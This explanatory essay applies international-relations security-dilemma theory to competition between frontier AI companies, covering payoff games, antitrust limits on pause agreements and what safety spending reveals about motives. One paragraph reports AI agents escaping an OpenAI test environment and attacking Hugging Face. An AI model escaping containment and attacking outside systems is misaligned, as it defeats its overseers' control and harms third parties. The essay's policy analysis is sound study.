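# The security dilemma between competing AI developers, and whether they can accept mutual safety constraints

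## The security dilemma and its parts

In international relations theory, a security dilemma is a situation in which many of the steps one party takes to become safer make others less safe, so parties that want only safety end up competing. Scholars developed the concept to explain arms races and wars between states that did not want to conquer anyone. What kind of agreement could slow the rivalry between AI companies, and between the governments behind them, depends partly on whether that rivalry is also a security dilemma.

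A security dilemma can arise between two frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. In a simple case, the leaders of both think their models are improving faster than safety research, and both would rather delay the next model by six months for testing. But each fears that if it waited and the other did not, its rival would gain the better model, the customers and more influence over how the technology develops, and might handle all of this less carefully. So both release on schedule. A mutual safety constraint, a limit on speed, deployment or practice that binds rival developers at the same time, would give both companies the testing time they want, but neither can create one alone.

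Now suppose that the leaders of one company would press on even if they were certain that the rival would hold back, though they too talk about the rival's recklessness. An outside observer would see the same race and hear much the same explanations for it. A credible promise by the rival to hold back would end the race in the original case, but here it would only give the ambitious company a lead.

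### Three parts

The political scientist John Herz, who named the security dilemma, argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that it arises wherever groups live side by side without a higher authority over them. Such groups have to worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate them, so they acquire more power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure and compels them to prepare for the worst. Because nobody in such a world ever feels entirely safe, a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins. Herz wrote of individuals and groups in general, so his wording does not confine the idea to states. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar concept at about the same time but was more pessimistic. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), he argued in a 1951 book that statesmen and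 diplomats had no prospect of overcoming the suspicion between them.

Later scholars have mostly built on Robert Jervis. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he traced the dilemma to the means states use to protect themselves and asked why it is severe in some periods and mild in others. His account has three parts, which are worth keeping separate because a remedy for one may not affect the others.

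His argument starts with the absence of any authority, such as a court or police force, that could enforce states' promises and punish those that cheat. Without one, a policy that would benefit every state if all cooperated may ruin a state that follows it alone.

Another part of the dilemma is uncertainty about a rival's motives, both now and in the future. Leaders who are content today cannot bind their successors, so a rival has to plan for the successors too. Conduct is also a poor guide to motive. Jervis gives the example of the French government of 1799, which wanted only to keep the Revolution's earlier gains but believed that only a military offensive could secure them. France wanted to be left in peace, but its neighbours still faced an attack.

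The remaining part, which turns fear into a dilemma, is that the means of protection can also threaten others. A householder who puts bars on the windows or avoids dark streets becomes safer, and only criminals have reason to mind. Britain before the First World War had no harmless way to protect itself. It depended on imports and needed a navy strong enough to keep the shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, British ministers objected that it could only be a weapon against them. Jervis thinks they were right that the fleet was aimed at Britain, but overlooked how their own navy endangered German trade and colonies, whether they intended it or not.

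### The offence-defence balance and distinguishability

Jervis argues that two variables determine how much one party's safety reduces that of the others. The first is the offence-defence balance, or whether it is easier to attack or to protect with the weapons available at the time. He divides this balance into cost and timing.

The course of an arms race depends on how much a state must spend to restore its safety after a rival increases its spending. If each state needs to spend only half as much as its rival's last increase, an increase of 100 leads to increases of 50 and then 25, and the race dies out. If each needs to spend one and a half times as much, the increases run 100, 150, 225 and keep growing. (The figures are only an illustration; Jervis makes the argument in words.) The course of a crisis depends on how much a state gains by striking first. If the advantage is large, even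 a peaceful government has reason to strike once war looks likely, and it knows that its rival has the same reason.

Distinguishability is whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis gives it more weight than the offence-defence balance because an advantage for the defence can only soften the dilemma, whereas a clear difference between the two kinds of preparation nearly abolishes it. Peaceful states can then recognise each other by what they buy, get warning when a neighbour starts to acquire the means of attack, and agree to ban those means.

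Diplomats at the disarmament talks between the world wars argued over whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga held that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it one is looking at. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that practical people could still recognise clear cases without a fine line. Jervis agrees with Simon, with reservations. A fort cannot be moved into a neighbour's territory, but anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive, covered Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973.

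The two variables together yield four situations.

| Situation | What follows | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Offence has the advantage; preparations look alike | Attack is the best protection, so peaceful states behave like aggressors | Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it |
| Defence has the advantage; preparations look alike | The dilemma operates, but each side gains more safety than the other loses | Fortified frontiers with armies and mobile guns behind them, close to the usual case in history |
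| Offence has the advantage; preparations differ | Peaceful states can show what they are, but aggression may still succeed | Hypothetical: both superpowers rely on missile submarines, and submarines are easy to hunt |
| Defence has the advantage; preparations differ | States can be safe without threatening anyone, and aggressors give themselves away | Both superpowers rely on missile submarines that neither can find |

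Submarines illustrate distinguishability, the ability to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. One side's submarine-launched missiles are of little use for destroying the other side's submarines, so each government can build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond. Ships, aircraft and sensors that hunt submarines would threaten the balance, and a government can show restraint by not buying them. Nuclear deterrence also reverses the ordinary meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". Jervis counts a shield over one's own cities as offensive, since a government that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack.

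Beliefs about weapons can matter as much as the weapons themselves. In 1914, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage, but generals expected short, decisive wars and rushed to mobilise before the enemy did. Jervis argues that Europe's governments acted as if they were in the most dangerous of the four situations, and that they would have been in the safest if they had understood the weapons they already owned.

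Other scholars describe the dilemma differently. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a defensive advantage makes reassurance harder because it encourages every state to adopt defensive arms, so a peaceful state must make large concessions to distinguish itself from an aggressive one. He concludes that states can safely reveal their motives only when offensive and defensive preparations differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always drives them to compete.

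### Fearful rivals and greedy ones

The theory gives two accounts of how a rivalry gets worse, and they imply opposite policies. The spiral model describes two security seekers, parties that would accept mutual restraint if they were sure the other side would keep to it. One arms out of fear. Its leaders know they mean no harm and assume the other side knows it too, so when the other side arms in response, they take this as a sign of aggression. The other side's leaders reason the same way.

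Jervis's example is a 1949 exchange in the American Senate over the treaty that founded NATO. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt targeted should remember the proverb about the guilty who flee when no man pursues. Senator Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars have cause to fear. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection could only be an admission of aggressive intent.

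The remedy for a spiral is reassurance. When Khrushchev offered to withdraw his missiles from Cuba in 1962, he stressed to Kennedy that the Soviet leaders knew they could not successfully attack the United States. Jervis reads this as an attempt to remove any American reason to strike first.

The deterrence model assumes a different kind of rival. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, describes this adversary as highly expansionist and sharing few interests with the defender. It understands that the defender is content with the status quo, so fear does not explain its behaviour. It reads concessions as weakness, and weakness on one issue as a sign of weakness on the rest. Under these assumptions, reassurance does harm because the adversary was never afraid and learns only that it can push further. Jervis, who did much to establish the spiral model, gives the standard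 example. British governments of the 1930s had learned from the First World War to look for fear behind a state's threats. They treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and a policy well designed for a peaceful Germany "helped destroy Europe".

In international relations theory, the deterrence model assumes a "greedy" rival. The equivalent among AI developers is a dominance seeker, which prefers to get ahead even when its rival restrains itself. Glaser chose the word "greedy" because the more common "expansionist" and "aggressive" don't distinguish between two motives. A state may expand because it wants more or because it is afraid, and a greedy state may also be afraid. He argues that the two standard models leave out this mixed type, although it may be important. He thinks concessions to a greedy state that already feels secure are always a mistake, but restraint towards a greedy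 and insecure one might still help, because the benefit of reducing the rival's fear could outweigh the loss of one's own strength. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, applies the distinction to American policy towards China and Russia. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state, while a government facing an insecure one has to take the security dilemma into account.

Jervis's two variables describe weapons and geography. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, adds what each side wants and what it knows about the other. A rival's greed makes the dilemma worse, because a security seeker facing a greedy neighbour has reason to seize advantages it would otherwise leave alone. The political scientist Randall Schweller disagrees about the label and would call any situation involving a greedy state a threat rather than a security dilemma.

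A rival's knowledge of a state's motives can ease the dilemma, but may not end it. Even a rival that is certain the state wants only security may expect an attack, because a frightened state can choose war to make itself safer. Glaser argues that the dilemma would dissolve only if the rival also knew that the state was not afraid of it. The same is true of the two AI companies. If the leaders of one are sure that the other is well-meaning, they may still expect it to race because they know that it fears them.

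A government further worsens the security dilemma when it overestimates how well others understand its intentions. Glaser describes a democracy that believes its openness has made its peaceful intentions obvious, so it sees no need to moderate its arms programme. Its rival is less sure and builds arms in response. The democracy then concludes that the rival must be greedy, because it assumes the rival knew there was no threat.

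### Two payoff tables

Small games show exactly how the two kinds of party differ. Each developer chooses either restraint or racing, meaning development at full speed. Its rival chooses at the same time, and the result depends on both choices. The numbers below are illustrative values for one developer, and higher numbers are better. Their order follows Jervis's rankings for states.

For a security seeker:

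| Own choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4 | 0 |
| Racing | 3 | 2 |

For a dominance seeker:

| Own choice | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 4 | 2 |

The only change is that the values for mutual restraint and for racing against a restrained rival are swapped. Two security seekers are in a stag hunt, a game in which each side prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to cooperate. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together but lose it if one of them runs after a rabbit. A security seeker that expects restraint does better by showing restraint (4 rather than 3), and one that expects racing does better by racing (2 rather than 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable once reached. Two security seekers may end up racing even though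 both prefer mutual restraint, because each doubts the other or doubts that the other trusts it.

Two dominance seekers are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. Racing yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races, so better information about the rival doesn't change either side's choice. Both race and receive 2, although mutual restraint would have given each of them 3, which leaves some room for agreement. Jervis points out that players in a prisoner's dilemma would each give up the power to defect if the others lost it too. A dominance seeker could thus accept a limit that someone enforces on both companies, but would break the same limit if it rested on promises. Repeating the game indefinitely also helps, because defection is then no longer the only rational choice.

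In a mixed pair, the dominance seeker races regardless, and the security seeker also races if it knows this. Until it knows, the dominance seeker has a strong incentive to pose as a security seeker, since its best result comes when only the rival holds back. Glaser also argues that a security seeker facing a greedy rival comes to value expansion for the sake of safety, so its preferences change from those of a stag hunt to those of a prisoner's dilemma. Some game theorists he consulted objected that a player's payoffs should not depend on whom it meets, and he concedes that a proper treatment needs a game of several rounds.

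If mutual racing were the worst result for a dominance seeker, say because it ended in disaster for both companies, its game would change again, this time to Chicken. A greater shared danger does not by itself make rivals cooperate, because in Chicken each side tries to convince the other that it will not stop, hoping the other will back down.

The order of the values determines which game the parties are playing, but their size also affects how confident a security seeker must be in its rival before restraint is the better choice. Jervis thinks that the fear of holding back alone, the 0 in both tables, drives the dilemma more than anything else. A party that could survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. American officials disagreed about whether the United States could safely wait when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's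 margin of safety was wide enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the weapon first.

Planners can also go wrong by leaving out a possible outcome. In 1903 the British officer W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. He ranked the outcomes if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that building was better on balance. He never listed the case in which neither built, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. When mutual restraint is left out of the comparison, a security seeker and a dominance seeker reach the same decision.

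## Does rivalry between AI developers meet the definition?

Whether AI companies can be in a security dilemma depends first on what "security" means for them. It is fairly clear what a state wants to protect, because an army can invade it. No rival can conquer an AI company that way. For a company, security could mean survival as a frontier developer, protection from an AI disaster, or a say in how powerful AI is used.

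### What a company has to protect

Survival is the most familiar concern for a developer that falls behind. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list ways an early lead can reinforce itself. The leader may keep its methods secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before others can. They also doubt that being first is always an advantage. A later entrant can build on the leader's research and knows more about the market, and the race may have no end point, in which case a company that loses six months can try to catch up.

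A rival's success threatens an AI company's survival in this sense, but a bakery faces the same threat when a better one opens across the street. If losing customers counts as insecurity, every competitive industry is in a security dilemma, and the term explains nothing about AI in particular.

An AI disaster is a shared hazard because it could harm every developer, whoever causes it. A company that trains faster raises this risk for itself as well as for others. Britain's navy protected it against blockade, but racing doesn't protect a company against an AI disaster, so two companies that feared only disaster would have no reason to speed up in response to each other. They might still move too fast, because part of the risk that a company's speed creates falls on others (the hazard externality), and a company that considers only the risk to itself will slow down less than everyone would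 like.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives a different reason for not stopping alone. In an essay quoted by Felstead (2026) in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the company argues that a unilateral pause would only change who is in front, and that a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), makes a similar point about states in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that not building AI may simply hand it to authoritarian powers.

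This argument depends on the third meaning of security, a say in how powerful AI is used. A company that cared only about survival would not mind whether the company that overtook it was careful. A company that cared only about preventing disaster would need a reason to think that leading lowers the risk, since its own models add to it. The reason has to be that the leader has influence, because others copy its practices, governments listen to it, and it is the first to decide how a very capable system is used.

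Influence of this kind depends partly on rank, so one company's gain can be another's loss even if neither means harm. A developer that builds a stronger model to keep its influence reduces the influence of a rival that also fears losing it, and the rival has reason to respond. This is the structure Jervis described. Both could still benefit from mutual restraint, since two companies that slow down equally keep their ranks and gain time for testing. Amodei makes a similar argument for coordinated pacing, which means holding capability growth to the rate at which safety work advances. He thinks this is possible without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead.

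The argument has two weak points. Felstead notes that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors, but if two companies each believe they are more careful than the other, at least one is wrong. The argument also depends on influence coming mainly from having the best model. A company may also gain influence by publishing its safety methods or allowing outside evaluations. Neither does a rival much harm, so the dilemma weakens as these ways of gaining influence become more effective.

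### An authority that could act

Unlike the groups Herz described, AI companies are subject to a higher authority, since governments can regulate them. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggests that governments could hold developers responsible for the risks they create, or limit their data centres' electricity and water use. Some American states already regulate developers. According to Tam's *United States*, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Bills in Congress would add evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none has become law.

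The lack of a common limit on speed is therefore a political choice, whereas no single state can reverse the lack of a world government.

The rivals who matter are abroad, and an American law cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model in China. That is a dilemma between countries, though, and Congress could still impose mutual constraints on American developers. How much these constraints set them back would depend on how far behind their foreign rivals were. No authority can enforce an agreement between the governments themselves, so this condition holds in full for states.

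Governments may also decline to act. The Trump administration has long favoured light regulation, according to The Times of Israel, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. For a company deciding this month whether to start a training run, having a government that will not act is no better than having no government, so the reply succeeds in the short run.

The claim that developers lack an enforcer is weaker over several years, because companies have some influence on what governments do. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that the leaders of both companies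 called for tighter rules again in November. The governments of 1914 had no higher legislature to petition. Developers do, so one that cites the lack of an enforcer while opposing the laws that would create one has a weak claim to be trapped.

### Competition law

Another problem is that competitors may break the law if they agree to slow down without waiting for a government. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are the standard example. Felstead points out that a coordinated pause takes this form, because competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products.

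A safety purpose may not protect an agreement between developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might treat pauses aimed at catastrophic risks more leniently, but he doubts a developer's lawyers would want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

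He applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, and the others learn of the failure and pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal contract between the developers risks per se condemnation. A version in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor is easier to defend, though one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's product. Features such as verification and penalties for defection would let rivals rely on the pause, but they would also prove that an agreement exists.

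*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a class action that four consumers filed in California on 18 September 2026 against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer to slow down and the response from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from competition law, and the plaintiffs cite this as a sign that the companies understood the risk. If the plaintiffs are right, companies take a legal risk when they publicly offer the reassurance that could end a spiral.

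American officials have sounded less severe, though they have said little about speed. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", or protecting the leaders from competitors. Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, suggested that existing law leaves room for work on safety and offered to meet developers. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that in September he said nobody had asked for a meeting. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)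 opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. European law has its own prohibition in Article 101 of the EU treaty, and *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) sets out the route to exemption.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, says a small group of companies should not write the rules for everyone under the protection of a waiver.

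Competition law is a real but narrow obstacle, which threatens private, binding agreements between companies on how fast they develop AI. Since 2014, official guidance has reassured companies that share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq considers this a model for sharing reports of weaknesses in AI models, but not necessarily for talks about release dates or the pace of development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange information about attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Any company may also slow down on its own, and a statute requiring all of them to stop at a certain threshold would remove most of the problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. States do not face this obstacle when they agree to limit their arsenals, because antitrust courts will not fine them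 for it.

### Telling protection from threat

The remaining condition concerns the means of protection. "Attack" keeps most of its military meaning between states, but between companies it has to mean something looser, such as taking away a rival's market or influence.

Much of the work on AI and the offence-defence balance deals with cyberattacks. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made an early contribution in 2019 by asking what happens if attacker and defender both invest more. Their simple models suggested that extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but if both search thoroughly enough, the defender will have found and repaired nearly all the flaws.

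Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, such as their choice of when and whom to strike, and nine that it favours defenders, such as their control over the design of the networks under attack. He considered how AI might change each and found no single answer to which side it will help. One reason may be that costs differ between organisations. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that the balance depends on whose costs AI cuts faster, and that well-funded defenders may gain while weaker organisations and states fall further behind.

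Four hard cases show how far Jervis's two variables carry over to AI.

*A model that finds software flaws.* The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for detecting weaknesses in software may also help attackers exploit them. Others can therefore judge whether such a model is meant for defense or attack only by how its owner uses it. According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, an opinion newsletter, Anthropic gives members of a consortium, Project Glasswing, exclusive access to a model that scans critical infrastructure for weaknesses. A foreign government without access sees that the model protects others and could be used against it. Between states, then, preparing to defend looks like preparing to attack, and the advantage depends on who acts faster on a newly found flaw. Between American companies, the model is mainly a commercial asset, because the law forbids them to break into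 each other's systems.

*Interpretability work that also speeds development.* Interpretability research studies how a model works internally. It might reveal that a model is deceiving its testers, but it might also help engineers build a more capable one. A rival cannot tell from the research which purpose it serves. If a company publishes its findings, every developer gets both benefits and no one gains a lead, though the shared danger may still grow if the findings speed development more than they improve safety. If the company keeps them secret, its safety work also increases its lead, and the case comes much closer to a security dilemma.

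When a developer builds a larger computing cluster, rivals can see the data centre but not whether its chips will train a stronger model, test an existing one or serve customers. The danger depends mostly on how much an early lead matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which an early lead in AI speeds the development of still better AI. If the loop is strong, a state has reason to act before its rival's cluster is running, which is the most dangerous of Jervis's four situations. The paper therefore argues that states would want assurances, for instance that another state's AI programme will not undermine their nuclear deterrents. If the loop is weak, a rival can respond by building its own cluster, and the competition is expensive but less dangerous.

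A developer that withholds a model may be protecting the public, or it may be using the model to build the next one. Outsiders cannot tell which, because they see no release in either case. An accident in July 2026 gave them a glimpse of one such model. About 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Roughly 95 per cent were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Cooperation between rivals has not extended to internal models. A joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 covered only released models, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Secrecy also makes restraint hard to verify, which is another obstacle to any agreement.

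States fit the definition fairly well. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate an adversary's missile submarines or build a missile defence without gaps. Either would weaken the adversary's ability to retaliate, even if the state that built it wanted only protection. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such systems. Rendall and colleagues think that even unjustified fears of a first strike might make governments quick to act in a crisis, much as mistaken beliefs about weapons did in 1914.

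Rivalry between AI companies meets the definition only in part. The companies' preparations are as hard to interpret as those of states, but the companies stand to lose influence and income to one another, and a legislature could give them the assurance they lack.

### Neighbouring ideas and the dispute over "arms race"

Writers on AI often use several other terms for the same rivalry. The situations these terms describe overlap with the security dilemma, and rivals can be in more than one at once.

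| Situation | What defines it | How it differs from a security dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | Rivals compete to build up military power | Greed alone can drive it, and a security dilemma can exist without weapons |
| Commercial race | Companies compete for customers and revenue | Nobody needs to feel unsafe |
| Collective action problem | Everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each party thinks it does better by defecting | The motive may be profit or convenience, as when fishing crews empty a lake |

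Askell and colleagues place the rivalry between AI companies in the last of these categories. They believe that many companies would prefer to be safer than competition allows, and their argument does not depend on companies fearing each other's intentions. It holds even if companies care only about profit, which they assume as a worst case but do not find plausible. This matters for the remedy, because companies that cut testing out of mutual fear may stop doing so once they trust each other, but companies that cut it to save money will need a rule or a penalty.

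Several writers object to calling AI competition an arms race. Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), argued that military spending on AI was too small to qualify, and that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), warned that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it discourages cooperation and may start one. The AI Now Institute calls the story of an arms race with China a critical asset for American AI companies, one that wins them the patronage of their own government and possibly of others.

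These objections are reasons to avoid the phrase and to doubt a common excuse for speed. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke the contest it was meant to win. But most of the security dilemma still applies, because it doesn't require missiles or large military budgets. Scharre worried that competitors who believe in a race will cut corners on testing, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn of something close to a spiral. If developers profit from the story of a dangerous rival, though, their claim to fear one is weak evidence that they do.

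## How security, profit and dominance motives explain safety investment

If a developer can profit from talking about a dangerous rival, its conduct, including its safety spending, is better evidence of its motives than its statements are. Security, profit and the wish for dominance all give a company reasons to spend on safety, but in different circumstances.

A security seeker tries to prevent an AI disaster and to keep enough influence to protect what it cares about. It wants a lead only for these purposes. A profit seeker maximises its expected future income and values safety only as far as it affects that income, which a disaster could wipe out. A dominance seeker maximises its position relative to its rivals, but has some interest in safety because a disaster could end its dominance.

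### What each motive predicts

Developers motivated by security, profit or dominance would all employ some safety researchers, so an outsider can learn more about a developer's motive from how its safety spending changes with circumstances than from whether it has a safety team.

| Situation | Security seeker | Profit seeker | Dominance seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival verifiably slows | Slows too, and moves resources to safety | May slow partly, hold its pace or speed up, depending on what a lead is worth | Keeps racing to use the opening |
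| The developer has a secure lead | Spends the lead on testing and safety research | Spends more on safety if extra speed no longer earns much | Widens the lead, and pays for the safety work it needs to control its own models |
| Customers cannot see the safety work | Pays for it anyway | Cuts it, unless it prevents lawsuits or a disaster that would end the business | Cuts it, unless it makes models easier to control |
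| The risk of disaster rises | Spends more, and slows if it trusts its rivals to slow | Responds to its own share of the loss, but may race on for a large prize | Races until the danger to itself outweighs the gain in rank |

Heavy safety spending by a developer with a secure lead reveals little about its motives, because even a leader that cares only about winning may be able to spend that much without risking its lead. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that divide their computing power between safety and performance. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and more safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. If one developer gets computing power cheaply enough, its rivals cannot compete, and it can invest heavily in safety without risking its win. A small subsidy, however, can make the race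 more dangerous. Askell and colleagues also note that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

Economic models also differ on how a profit-seeking company responds to rising risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two companies that can each release a product now or test it first. The company that releases first gets a larger market share. When the product is unlikely to be dangerous, both may release too early. At higher risk, they may wait too long because each hopes to learn from the other's release. At still higher risk, neither releases early, which also maximises their joint profit. The profit motive alone can therefore make a company very cautious. But Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw a dangerous product after one period and cause no further harm.

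*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result for a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work, in which the winner takes nearly everything. A company that comes second has no chance of controlling the technology, so even a small chance of controlling it safely is a reason to go first. Greater danger does not slow this race, but making companies pay for the damage they cause can, and so can an agreement to share the winner's profits. A profit-seeking company's response to danger thus depends largely on how much the runner-up gets to keep.

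An observer would learn more from how a developer responds to a rival's verified slowdown. A developer that keeps racing when it knows its rival has stopped is probably not seeking security. One that slows down too is probably not seeking dominance, but it could be seeking either security or profit. Those two motives would lead to different investment in safety work that customers cannot see, especially work that protects outsiders from harms too small or too hard to trace to threaten the company. A profit seeker has no reason to pay for that work.

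### Why profit can pay for safety

Customers who can tell a safe product from a dangerous one will pay more for the safe one. A company that sells dangerous products also loses its reputation, faces lawsuits and invites stricter regulation. Askell and colleagues conclude that a company which expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for many years has good commercial reasons to develop its products responsibly. It has to weigh those reasons against the cost of testing and research and the sales it gives up, for instance by limiting how fast a self-driving car can go.

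Customers can reward safety only if they know how safe the product is. Most buyers of AI cannot inspect it, just as passengers cannot inspect the software that flies an aeroplane. Neural networks, the technology behind current AI models, are even harder to judge because even specialists struggle to explain the networks' decisions. A developer may also misjudge the safety of its own product, and then it will spend the wrong amount on safety even if customers would reward the right amount.

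Customers' demand for safety also doesn't fully account for harm to people who never bought the product. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Such a fault also endangers pedestrians and other drivers, but only the car's buyer can pay extra for better brakes. Askell and colleagues give facial recognition as another example. A government might use it to suppress political speech, and a company that built in safeguards might never recover their cost. Microsoft therefore asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing such risks.

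The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source.

The law can fill some of these gaps by making companies pay for the harm they cause. Choi and colleagues find that the interests of a company without competitors match society's when its share of the cost of harm equals its share of the total benefit, meaning its profit plus its customers' gains. If customers gain twice as much from a model as its developer earns, the developer receives a third of the total benefit and should pay for a third of any harm. If it pays less, it will tend to release too early, and if it pays for all the harm, it will tend to wait too long. Two competing companies may release too early even when each pays the right share, because both want the larger market share that an early release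 brings.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model how much companies that deploy AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) spend on checking the agents' work. Each company minimises the cost of checking plus its own share of the damage from unchecked mistakes. As that share approaches zero, spending on checking falls to the lowest feasible level. A company also checks less when its agents are better behaved, so progress in making AI safe partly replaces spending on catching its failures.

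A profit seeker also has a reason to pay for safety that does not depend on customers or courts. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a market in which a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm therefore has a selfish reason not to let capability get far ahead of safety, and two profit seekers can sometimes keep to a slower pace. This is easier if they also give some weight to society's losses.

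That reason covers only the company's own losses. A developer worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so if its model might do $100 trillion of damage, a pure profit seeker takes only one per cent of the harm into account. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that some developers' leaders speak of AGI in existential terms while the industry competes aggressively for market share. Such talk fits a security seeker, but a profit seeker also has reason to worry about human extinction, because extinction would end its income.

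### What the public figures can show

Better figures on safety spending would help test these predictions, but the available ones are poor. In the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" next to the money going into more powerful models. Olson called the underlying count a rough estimate, and any such count depends on who counts as a safety worker. An engineer who makes a model follow instructions more reliably may be improving its safety, its sales or both.

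Published research is easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* collected the titles of research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and had a language model judge which of them concerned safety. The author warns against comparing DeepMind with the other two, because an index of papers and the front page of a company's website are not equivalent sources. Counting titles also doesn't measure cost, since a short paper on testing and a training run that occupied a whole data centre each count once.

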